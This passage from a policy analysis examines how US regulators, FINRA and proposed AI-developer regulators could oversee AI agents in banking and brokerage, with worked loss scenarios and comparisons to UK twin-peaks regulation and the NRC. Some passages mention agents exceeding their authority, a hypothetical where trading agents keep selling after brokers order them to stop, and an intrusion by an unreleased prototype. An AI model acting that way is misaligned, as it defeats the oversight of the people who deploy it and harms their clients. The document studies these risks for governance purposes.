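In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were already asking banks to map their AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to show whether they had kill switches. By October the three agencies were asking more specific questions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked how a bank stops an agent from exceeding its authority, who approves the agent's actions and how the bank can shut it down. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment in October.

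On 4 November, the OCC issued the fullest public follow-up, a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the federal government's new name for AI in general and does not refer to machines that surpass people. The framework's 16 components cover matters such as permitted uses, human oversight, suppliers and recovery from failure.

The OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge an agent by what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-following program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal documents. By this test, Knight Capital's router would have been rated much riskier than the agent that ran Anthropic's shop.

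The framework also deals with suppliers that change a model after a bank has checked it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says a single validation may not be enough if a supplier's update or a new prompt changes how the system behaves. Examiners may therefore ask whether the supplier has to tell the bank about updates. But the OCC created no new requirements or expectations and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, so a bank that ignores it breaks no rule, at least until an examiner finds something unsafe.

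### A billion dollars in one afternoon

Suppose five brokers each use an AI agent to manage accounts for 40,000 clients, and all five agents run on the same frontier model. One afternoon the model misreads a company announcement as the start of a financial crisis. The agents sell shares for $4 billion that were worth $5 billion that morning, and prices recover the next day. The 200,000 clients have lost $1 billion, or $5,000 each. Nobody attacked the agents, and each stayed within the authority its broker had given it.

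SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. An incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

If the clients lost a little more, the developer could still argue that SB 53 does not cover this kind of loss. The law does not count a fall in the value of equity as a loss of property. Here the clients received too little cash for their shares, which is arguably different, but a court would have to decide. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier draft covered "damage to rights in money or property", which would have fitted trading losses better.

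The requirement about the model's conduct is harder to get round. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

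Selling shares too cheaply is none of these, so SB 53 would not cover the loss even if it were $10 billion. The New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to California's that they probably wouldn't cover it either.

If the brokers instead ordered their agents to stop and the agents kept trading, the model might have evaded its users' control. If it had, and losses exceeded $1 billion, the developer would have to report the incident to California's emergency office within 15 days. But the attorney general could penalise the developer only for failing to report, making a false statement or breaking a promise in its framework. SB 53 would not let the state suspend the model or make the developer repay the clients.

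SR 26-2 does not help either, because it excludes AI agents, is not binding, and is for banking organisations, whereas many brokers are independent of any bank. The OCC's framework likewise does not lead to examinations of independent brokers.

The market access rule, the securities rule that applied to Knight, would require the brokers to limit their agents' orders. But each client sells only $25,000 of ordinary shares, so the orders might pass if the brokers set a separate limit for each account. A limit on each firm's total sales could block them. Each broker sells $1 billion of shares that morning, so pausing its agent after $100 million would have prevented about 90% of the sales.

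Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that the SEC oversees. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to ensure that it complies with securities law. A firm authorised to trade for clients without asking each time will often also owe them the duties of an investment adviser, including a duty to act in their interest. These duties still apply when the firm hands the decisions to an agent.

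FINRA therefore has the clearest duty to act after the loss. Federal law requires it to enforce its own rules and the securities laws against its members unless it has a reasonable excuse. It could inspect all five brokers, and the clients could seek compensation through its arbitration system. The SEC can also take enforcement action and briefly suspend trading in an emergency.

But FINRA oversees the conduct of each broker. If all five tested their agents, limited the size of each trade and checked the supplier's records, FINRA might find that they had all obeyed the rules, because none of them could have known that the other four used the same model. Neither FINRA nor the SEC could order the developer to withdraw the faulty version. A 1962 law gives bank regulators some power to examine services that outside companies perform for banks, but securities regulators have no comparable general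 power over a broker's suppliers.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the federal financial regulators together, is supposed to identify threats to the whole financial system. It could investigate the shared model and make recommendations, but it could not give the developer orders. So although the brokers' supervisor has a clear duty to act, no authority is clearly responsible for getting the fault in the shared model fixed.

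### When the customer supplies the agent

The case is harder when the broker did not choose the agent. Investors can now connect their own agents to a brokerage account and let them place trades. Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, says customers are responsible for what those agents do.

A reasonable argument for holding the customer responsible for an agent's losses is that the customer picks the agent, writes its instructions and decides how much money it controls, and the broker may see none of this. A broker that had to cover every bad trade would probably ban outside agents, or allow only its own. But the customer usually has no way to test the model, while the broker sees every order and can prevent a loss by capping or refusing the order.

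The SEC dealt with an older version of this problem in 2010. Some brokers were letting customers' automated systems send orders straight to exchanges in the broker's name, unchecked. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, compared this to lending a car to a friend without a driving licence. The market access rule ended the practice, and it applies to a customer's orders regardless of who wrote the customer's software. However, an order that spends the customer's own cash on a terrible investment might not break any limit. Also, a retail broker that sends its orders through another firm may not have direct access to an exchange. The rule's main duties then fall on the other firm, which does not know the customer.

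FINRA has told brokers that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report warned them that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or reach decisions through steps that are hard to trace. A customer's agent may do the same, but FINRA addresses these warnings to its members and has no authority over private investors.

Several of the protections in the first version of the case also weaken. Brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but here the broker recommends nothing. A company that sells a trading agent might count as an investment adviser, which federal law defines as someone in the business of giving advice on securities for pay. A developer whose general-purpose model merely runs inside the agent would have a good argument that it is not an adviser. If 200,000 customers'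 agents all used the faulty model, the customers could lose the same $1 billion and find it much harder to show that anyone had breached a duty to them.

Prudential rules still protect the broker. Suppose a customer has $10,000, borrows another $10,000 from the broker, and lets an AI agent buy $20,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 60%, they are worth $8,000, and the customer owes $2,000 more than that. Limits on such loans and the broker's own capital requirement are meant to protect the broker against this $2,000 shortfall. No prudential rule protects the customer's original $10,000, because private individuals are not required to hold capital or have a risk committee or a kill switch.

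FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* notes that members of Congress have raised reports of outside agents taking unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts. Federal law limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment. But a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to access the account and had not yet told the bank to stop that person's access. A bank could argue that this rule also covers payments made by an agent if the customer gave it a password.

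At a Senate hearing, Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned of a larger danger, a bank run started by agents looking for signs of trouble. If 500,000 depositors' agents each moved $20,000 after the same rumour, $10 billion would leave the bank, perhaps within minutes. The depositors would each have acted sensibly, and no regulator would be supervising them.

### Restraint or an unclaimed responsibility

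There is a sensible case for the agencies' caution, since detailed rules for agents written in April 2026 might already be out of date, and banks would be spending money to comply with them. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the exclusion as an acknowledgement that a fixed framework could not keep up and that existing duties remained in force. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also argues that examiners have tools they can use now. An ordinary internal audit found the agents' mistakes at the lender Guda and colleagues describe, which gives this view some support. But Guda and colleagues treat the exclusion as evidence of a gap between what agents can do and what regulators have addressed.

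On the other reading, everyone has left the problem to someone else. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers are left to work out the controls on agents for themselves, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used the technology at the start of that period, so the percentage is little guide to how many cases there are now.

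A better argument for this reading is how firms expand an agent's authority. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that introduce an agent to advise staff and then gradually relax its limits. Eventually the agent acts alone under controls designed for a cautious trial. One team owns the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, so nobody can say who authorised the result. A rule requiring a named person to approve each increase in an agent's authority would address this, and it would not go out of date as models improved.

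The case for holding off on rules for AI agents is stronger for large banks than for the other deployers in this section, because bank examiners can ask questions and act against unsafe practices before anyone writes such rules. That case depends on examiners being willing and able to use their powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to reverse recent policy changes that she says weaken those powers and leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

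Independent brokers also have supervisors, but those supervisors cannot correct a model that the brokers share. Private investors have no supervisor. The comment process promised in April might not help with either problem, because its questions about AI concern use by banks, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

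## Proposals to use financial regulation's tools on AI developers

FINRA oversees American brokers, but no federal body has comparable authority over the companies that develop the AI models brokers use. Some proposals would fill this gap with tools from financial regulation: an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, rules that apply to developers because of their size, and a safety buffer modelled on bank capital. Any of these might make frontier models safer without addressing a trading agent's losses, so a proposal that resembles financial regulation may not cover both model developers and the firms that deploy agents in markets.

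### How FINRA works under the SEC

FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms (FINRA, 2026). The industry funds it, and most brokers must belong to it to do business.

If FINRA wanted to cap how much a broker's AI agent may trade in a day, its staff would draft the rule and its board would approve it, but the rule would normally take effect only after the SEC also approved it. FINRA's examiners would check that brokers followed the rule, and FINRA could fine or expel a broker that didn't. The broker could appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, act against brokers directly and punish FINRA for neglecting its duties.

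The board's membership is the main protection against industry control. Under FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 seats, with one for FINRA's chief executive, ten for the industry and the rest for the public, so public members outnumber industry members by between one and four. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, which would undo a reform that followed an SEC case against FINRA's predecessor. If the report is right and the SEC agrees, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA would have to follow FINRA's earlier board rules to keep this protection.

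### Release restrictions and two plans

The idea gained support after the federal government restricted several models without a standing procedure for doing so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in Bloomberg that both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Thomas (2026) writes in the Lawfare essay *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by the end of July.

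The government was in effect applying a capability rule without publishing what would trigger it. It could hold back a model, which the state laws on developers cannot do, but a developer could not tell beforehand whether its model would be stopped or what changes would satisfy officials. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), claimed that the administration was "regularly" preventing releases on unspecified criteria, though Eastland and Cook describe only the two cases.

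On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Google had proposed a similar structure in June. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would measure models' capabilities to decide which count as frontier models, and would test those for safety and security. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that touched on national security.

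Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model on sale in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

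Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Eastland and Cook reported that the administration was considering something similar. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. They said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal and President Trump had not yet done so. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals to strengthen cybersecurity and preserve America's lead in AI. The Treasury did not immediately comment. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

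The unnamed sources also said the plan was meant to please both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that wanted more predictable treatment. Both industries would help set the safety standards. This is the closest link to finance in either plan, but it treats banks and brokers as possible victims of someone else's model and does not address what their own agents might do.

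### The accord, Clayton and the new Congress

The administration has not announced a FINRA-style body since then. On 3 September a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026), still described the idea as under consideration. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

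FINRA writes one set of rules for all its members, sends its own examiners and can punish a firm, and the SEC supervises FINRA. Under the accord, by contrast, each company sets up its own controls and hires its own auditor, and nobody can fine a company that falls short. The accord may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even by companies that did not sign. In a negligence suit against a developer, the absence of an outside auditor might count against it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

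On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would also belong to it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows from experience how the SEC supervises FINRA. He and Bessent both understand the FINRA model well, but this doesn't show that the force has adopted it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force formally approved its charter in mid-October.

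Members of the force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By the end of December 2026, the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process to ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. This process is aimed at the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face intrusion. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these milestones concerns losses at the firms that use the models.

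Thomas acknowledges that a regulator would need a statute to make rules that bind every frontier developer. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. A statute will therefore need some Republican votes and, in practice, probably Trump's signature.

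The Democrats have not settled how Congress should divide responsibility for AI among its committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would make audits compulsory on at least that subject without the need for a new industry body.

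### Whether the industry would control its regulator

FINRA's record gives critics some support. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but did not use it on any firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 and zero.

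Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations could play a narrow part in governing AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Steele wrote the paper, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

From 2004 the SEC supervised the capital and risk controls of the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns had been sold, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had made it clear that voluntary regulation does not work. Because the programme was voluntary and run by a public agency, it is a better argument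 against the first stage of Hassabis's plan than against a compulsory self-regulatory body like FINRA.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare industry funding to the market for credit ratings before 2008, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. They also mention "composition drift", in which public board members acquire conflicts of interest over time. But they think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer if its designers separate three jobs:

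- People without any AI company's money behind them would define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- The industry would pay for shared testing tools.
- Independent institutions would carry out the tests, for example by pairing the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil-rights group.

Nguyen and colleagues would also require a developer that promises several years of funding to promise access to its models, including unreleased ones, for the same period. That would fix a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI decided which days the outside researchers could examine. It would help less against the interruption to AISI's access, because that came from the US government.

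To address the worry about industry control, Thomas relies more on voting and incentives. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new independent governor would need approval from a majority of both groups. A levy on companies that supply computation would fund the body. These companies would pass the levy on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold funding. If the body failed to write a rule on a subject the supervising agency had named, the agency could write its own. Thomas also expects members to want their rivals examined, because each rule burdens some developers more than others.

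If there are ten industry governors, the voting rule requires a majority of six, so five could block any independent candidate they thought too strict. The point about rivals seems right for rules that burden one company more than another, but it fails for rules that all of them dislike. If every developer would save money by cutting a 30-day test to ten days, none has a reason to defend the longer one. In those cases, the main protection is the supervising agency's power to step in, and that depends on the agency understanding the subject.

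### Federal control and the Constitution

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about nearly the opposite, that the government would end up controlling the industry's regulator. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves in many respects, and an early SEC chairman said the government would hold power over them in reserve and hope never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the industry bodies' rules. Cato calls some of this growth in federal authority justified, but it expects the same to happen with AI, which would eliminate the speed that makes self-regulation attractive.

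A current example supports part of this prediction. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades that the stock exchanges and FINRA run jointly. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it, because governance by 29 owners had made it hard to administer. Its operating costs had reached almost $250 million a year. The example may show only that 29 organisations are too many to run one system, since the SEC did not object to the industry's judgement about what to record.

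Cato also points out that the law makes it hard for a private regulator to have both speed and power. A private body may help regulate if public officials keep the final say, and courts expect more review for more severe decisions. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found early in the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Blocking a model's release could cost a developer billions of dollars, so the developer would have a strong case for similar protection. An AI body could then test a model in 30 days and still be unable to stop its release until a government agency had acted.

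Cato would therefore divide the work among several private bodies and leave coercive decisions to the government. A cybersecurity body would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a body for biological risks would answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would set the capability thresholds and the minimum testing standard. Cato's examples do not include financial losses, but by the same logic, a body for financial agents would answer to the SEC or the bank regulators.

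That would separate oversight of model risk from oversight of deployer risk. But the bodies would all compete for the same few specialists, and one body could clear a developer's model while another did not. Cato recognises a different danger, that developers would look for the most lenient body, and relies on the common minimum standard to prevent it.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that Congress cannot lawfully copy FINRA, because FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. That clause sets out how people who exercise significant executive power must be appointed, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's examiners and board members enforce federal law without being appointed this way. The foundation made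 this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, but the brief is one side's submission, not a ruling, and FINRA continues to operate.

Thomas's design requires the supervising agency to approve every rule and lets it keep its own power to enforce. This answers a related objection, that Congress may not hand lawmaking power to private parties, but not Morgan's objection that it is unlawful to insulate the board from the president. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. This is a leading reason Thomas prefers a private board, whose members the president could not remove. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting the president appoint and remove the board, but the body would then be about as independent as an ordinary agency.

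Competition law is another obstacle, and the article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the central legal limit on self-regulation. If rival developers agree to delay certain models, they could be restricting supply as well as protecting the public. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from competition law.

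Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages, including industry funding, quick procedures and freedom to pay market salaries, but replies that it never has. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. This practical argument is probably the best one for the FINRA model, since a regulator without capable staff could not test anything.

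### What a securities regulator would add

The SEC has more experience than any other agency in reviewing an industry body's rules and hearing appeals against its decisions. According to Thomas, the SEC lacks the technical staff to judge tests for cyber or biological capability, and the security clearances and secure facilities this requires. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body that held unreleased models from every frontier developer would quickly produce such information and be an obvious target for foreign spies.

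Suppose the new body finds that a model can take over a defended company network and blocks its release. The developer appeals, arguing that the test network was unrealistically easy. The SEC could check that the body had followed its procedure and treated the developer fairly, but it would need outside experts to decide whether the network was too easy. For hacking and biological weapons, then, the SEC would contribute legal supervision but little technical judgment.

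Thomas would rather build the supervising agency around CAISI, which already tests models before release. But Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Many people also believed that CAISI had lost influence in disputes within the administration.

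The SEC would be more useful if a shared model caused losses in the markets. In the earlier example of five brokers whose agents shared a faulty model, neither FINRA nor the SEC had power over the developer. If the SEC also supervised a body with power over developers, one agency could connect losses at several brokers to the same model and act against both the brokers and the developer, which no American authority can do at present.

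The published plans do not include a duty to investigate faults that affect many financial firms at once. Hassabis's body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, not for a tendency to sell shares at the wrong moment. Thomas's board would likewise write rules against catastrophic risk. The SEC would still have no authority over an agent that approves loans at a bank. The FINRA proposals therefore use the structure of a financial regulator to apply what is otherwise a capability rule. Congress could change this fairly easily by adding that duty and letting the SEC share what it learned with bank regulators.

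OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public. If they do, the SEC will gain its normal authority over what they tell investors, whether or not there is an AI regulator. A developer might then have to disclose that a dangerous model could harm its business. That disclosure would protect the developer's shareholders but do little for the customers of a bank that someone attacks using the model.

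### Rules triggered by the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) borrows an idea from bank supervision. A bank supervisor examines the whole bank instead of licensing each loan, and the paper proposes that frontier AI rules apply to the whole company instead of to particular models or uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute thresholds for individual models are an increasingly poor proxy for capability and also miss dangers that come from how a developer runs its business, such as poor security or careless use of its own unreleased systems. Rules for particular uses come too late to address these dangers and can burden many ordinary businesses that did nothing to create the dangers. They would instead apply regulation based on a feature of the company, such as very large yearly spending on AI research and development.

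If the spending threshold were $1 billion a year, a developer that spent $3 billion would be covered for everything it does, even if it kept each model just under a compute threshold. The rule would also cover an unreleased prototype like the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, which EU law probably did not cover. The developer could try to split itself into four companies that spend $750 million each, but the regulator could add up spending across a corporate group, as bank supervisors already do with exposures.

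The trigger works much less well for small firms that use rented models. A trading firm with 30 employees might rent a model, spend $2 million a year on AI and let an agent place $500 million of orders a day. It would fall far below the spending threshold, although its agent could do as much damage as Knight's router. The security firm that builds powerful hacking software around a rented model would also fall below it. Lowering the threshold to $2 million would cover both firms, but it would also cover thousands of harmless companies, and the main attraction of a company-level rule is that it spares them.

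Open models are another difficulty, because the company that spent the money may not control the copies. A smaller developer may also come close to the frontier cheaply. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook describe as a rival to more expensive American systems. Thomas would deal with open models by placing duties on the businesses that deploy them. These businesses could use only models on a public register and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. This may work, but it brings back the duties on users that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

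A company-level trigger also conflicts somewhat with a FINRA-style body. Thomas notes that Anthropic's policy paper uses a combination of financial tests to identify frontier developers. A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of complying, but it also denies them a vote on rules that may later bind them. Thomas therefore wants start-ups that develop new models to be members, and would let the supervising agency set the threshold because the largest companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

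Regulating the whole company would combine oversight of model development and agent deployment only where one company does both. If a developer also ran agents that managed customers' savings, one team of examiners could trace a fault from training to the customer's account. If a bank rented the model instead, those examiners would see only the developer's part of the problem, and the bank's own supervisor would remain responsible for the rest.

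### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Mehta's 2026 proposal adapts banks' capital requirements. A developer would have to hold larger safety buffers, such as more hours of testing, as its exposure grew. The measure of exposure is

Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach

In an invented example, a model's score is its training compute, in units of 10^26 FLOP, multiplied by its autonomy (how much it does without human approval) and its reach (how widely people use it), each rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 4 units of compute starts as an office assistant with autonomy of 0.25 and reach of 0.2, so its score is 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2. Customers then turn it into an agent that acts mostly alone, which raises its autonomy to 0.75 and its score to 0.6. Finally, its use triples, which raises its reach to 0.6 and its score to 1.8. If the regulator requires 10,000 hours of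 testing per unit of score, the requirement grows from 2,000 hours to 18,000, although the developer never retrained the model.

The formula improves on a compute threshold, which would treat the model the same throughout. It includes a rough proxy for capability, a choice that deployers make, and the spread of one model across many firms. Neither ordinary capability rules nor supervision of single firms measures that spread well. On paper, the formula comes closer to combining the two tasks than a FINRA-style body or a company-level trigger.

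Because the formula multiplies its factors, one very small factor can make the whole score too low. An unreleased prototype with 4 units of compute and autonomy of 0.75 has no customers, so its reach might be 0.01. Its score would be 0.03, which requires only 300 hours of testing. Yet most of the activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came from such a prototype. Reach would have to count the systems a model might get into as well as the people who use it, which is much harder to measure. The formula also halves the required buffer when a developer learns to train a model with half the compute, even if the new model is just as capable.

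Testing can make a fault less likely, but unlike capital, it can't absorb the losses if one occurs. Suppose 18,000 hours of testing cut the yearly chance of a serious fault from 1% to 0.1%, and the fault would cost brokers' clients $1 billion. The average yearly loss would fall from $10 million to $1 million, but the clients would still lose the full $1 billion if the fault occurred.

A bank's capital also falls as it takes losses, so its supervisor can see that it is in trouble. A developer that has done 18,000 hours of testing still has that total after its model fails, so the size of the buffer gives no such warning. Early intervention does carry over from banking. A regulator could stop a developer from adding customers, or from selling versions with more autonomy, until its testing had caught up with its exposure.

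A buffer that worked like capital would have to be money or insurance. If the developer held $400 million and the law made it liable, the clients could recover up to 40% of their loss. Money suits losses like these, which are measurable and limited. No plausible sum would make up for a biological attack, so testing hours are the better tool for that risk. A government that wanted protection against both kinds of harm would have to require a financial buffer and testing hours, and the amount of each would depend on different facts.

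A regulator of developers could not collect those facts on its own, because the bank or broker decides how much autonomy and money to give the agent.

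## How two regulators could work together

A regulator of frontier developers and a financial supervisor would each have information the other needs. Two past splits of government regulators are useful precedents, although neither is a direct test for AI. Britain split its financial regulator into one body for the financial soundness of firms and another for their conduct. The United States broke up its nuclear agency because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated it.

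### Twin peaks

In 1995 Michael Taylor, a specialist in financial regulation, proposed that Britain have two financial regulators, one for the soundness of firms and one for how they treat customers. He called the arrangement "twin peaks". Taylor recalls that until then most people thought the structure of regulation made little difference to the quality of supervision. The government rejected his plan and gave both jobs to the Financial Services Authority (FSA).

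The 2008 crisis was evidence against that choice. In its report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA admitted that it had put too much effort into conduct and too little into the soundness of large banks. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks, since mis-selling produces complaints while a weak bank can look healthy throughout a boom. Taylor (2009), in *The Road From “Twin Peaks” – And The Way Back*, concluded that some version of twin peaks would probably suit the United States better than a single regulator, though he had proposed twin peaks himself.

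Other countries' records are mixed. Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998 and got through the 2008 financial crisis without losing a major bank, but Chinese demand for its minerals also helped. The Netherlands had a similar structure, and its government still had to rescue several of its largest banks.

In 2013, Britain divided the FSA's work between the FCA (conduct) and the PRA (soundness) under the *Financial Services Act 2012*. Section 3D of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires each regulator to consult the other before using a power in a way that may seriously harm the other's objectives. Each must also, where appropriate, get information and advice from the other on matters that concern both. Section 3E requires a memorandum explaining how they will do this, and the regulators presented a version to Parliament in July 2019 (the FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding*).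 The two chief executives sit on each other's boards, according to the PRA's *Working with the FCA*.

Section 3I settles who wins some disagreements. The PRA can order the FCA not to act if three conditions hold:

- the FCA proposes to use its regulatory or insolvency powers on firms that the PRA authorises;
- the PRA thinks this may threaten the financial system, or make a firm fail in a way that harms the system;
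- the PRA thinks its order is necessary to prevent that.

Suppose the FCA wants a bank to pay £3 billion in compensation immediately, but the bank has only £2 billion of capital above its minimum. If the bank's failure would endanger others, the PRA could use section 3I to make the FCA wait. The FCA has no matching power over the PRA. The PRA appears never to have used its power, perhaps because the two regulators settle disputes earlier, or because the FCA avoids proposals it expects the PRA to block.

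The PRA and FCA's best-known joint case involved a software failure at TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 the bank moved to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. The two regulators investigated together and fined TSB £48.65 million, treating the failure as both a conduct problem and a resilience problem. But they announced the fines in December 2022, more than four and a half years after the failure, so the case is weak evidence of how two regulators would cope with an emergency.

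The PRA and FCA also had the advantage of both supervising TSB, so either could demand its records. A frontier AI regulator and a financial supervisor would lack this advantage because they would mostly oversee different companies. Each would depend on the other for information about the companies it didn't supervise.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage civilian nuclear power and also license and inspect the plants. Critics thought an agency that wanted more reactors would be too lenient on safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and inspection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

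After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work, even after the separation.

The commission also described a missed warning from September 1977, when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Staff at the manufacturer and the NRC knew about the error, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned of it. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The NRC then set up an office to compare operating data from all plants.

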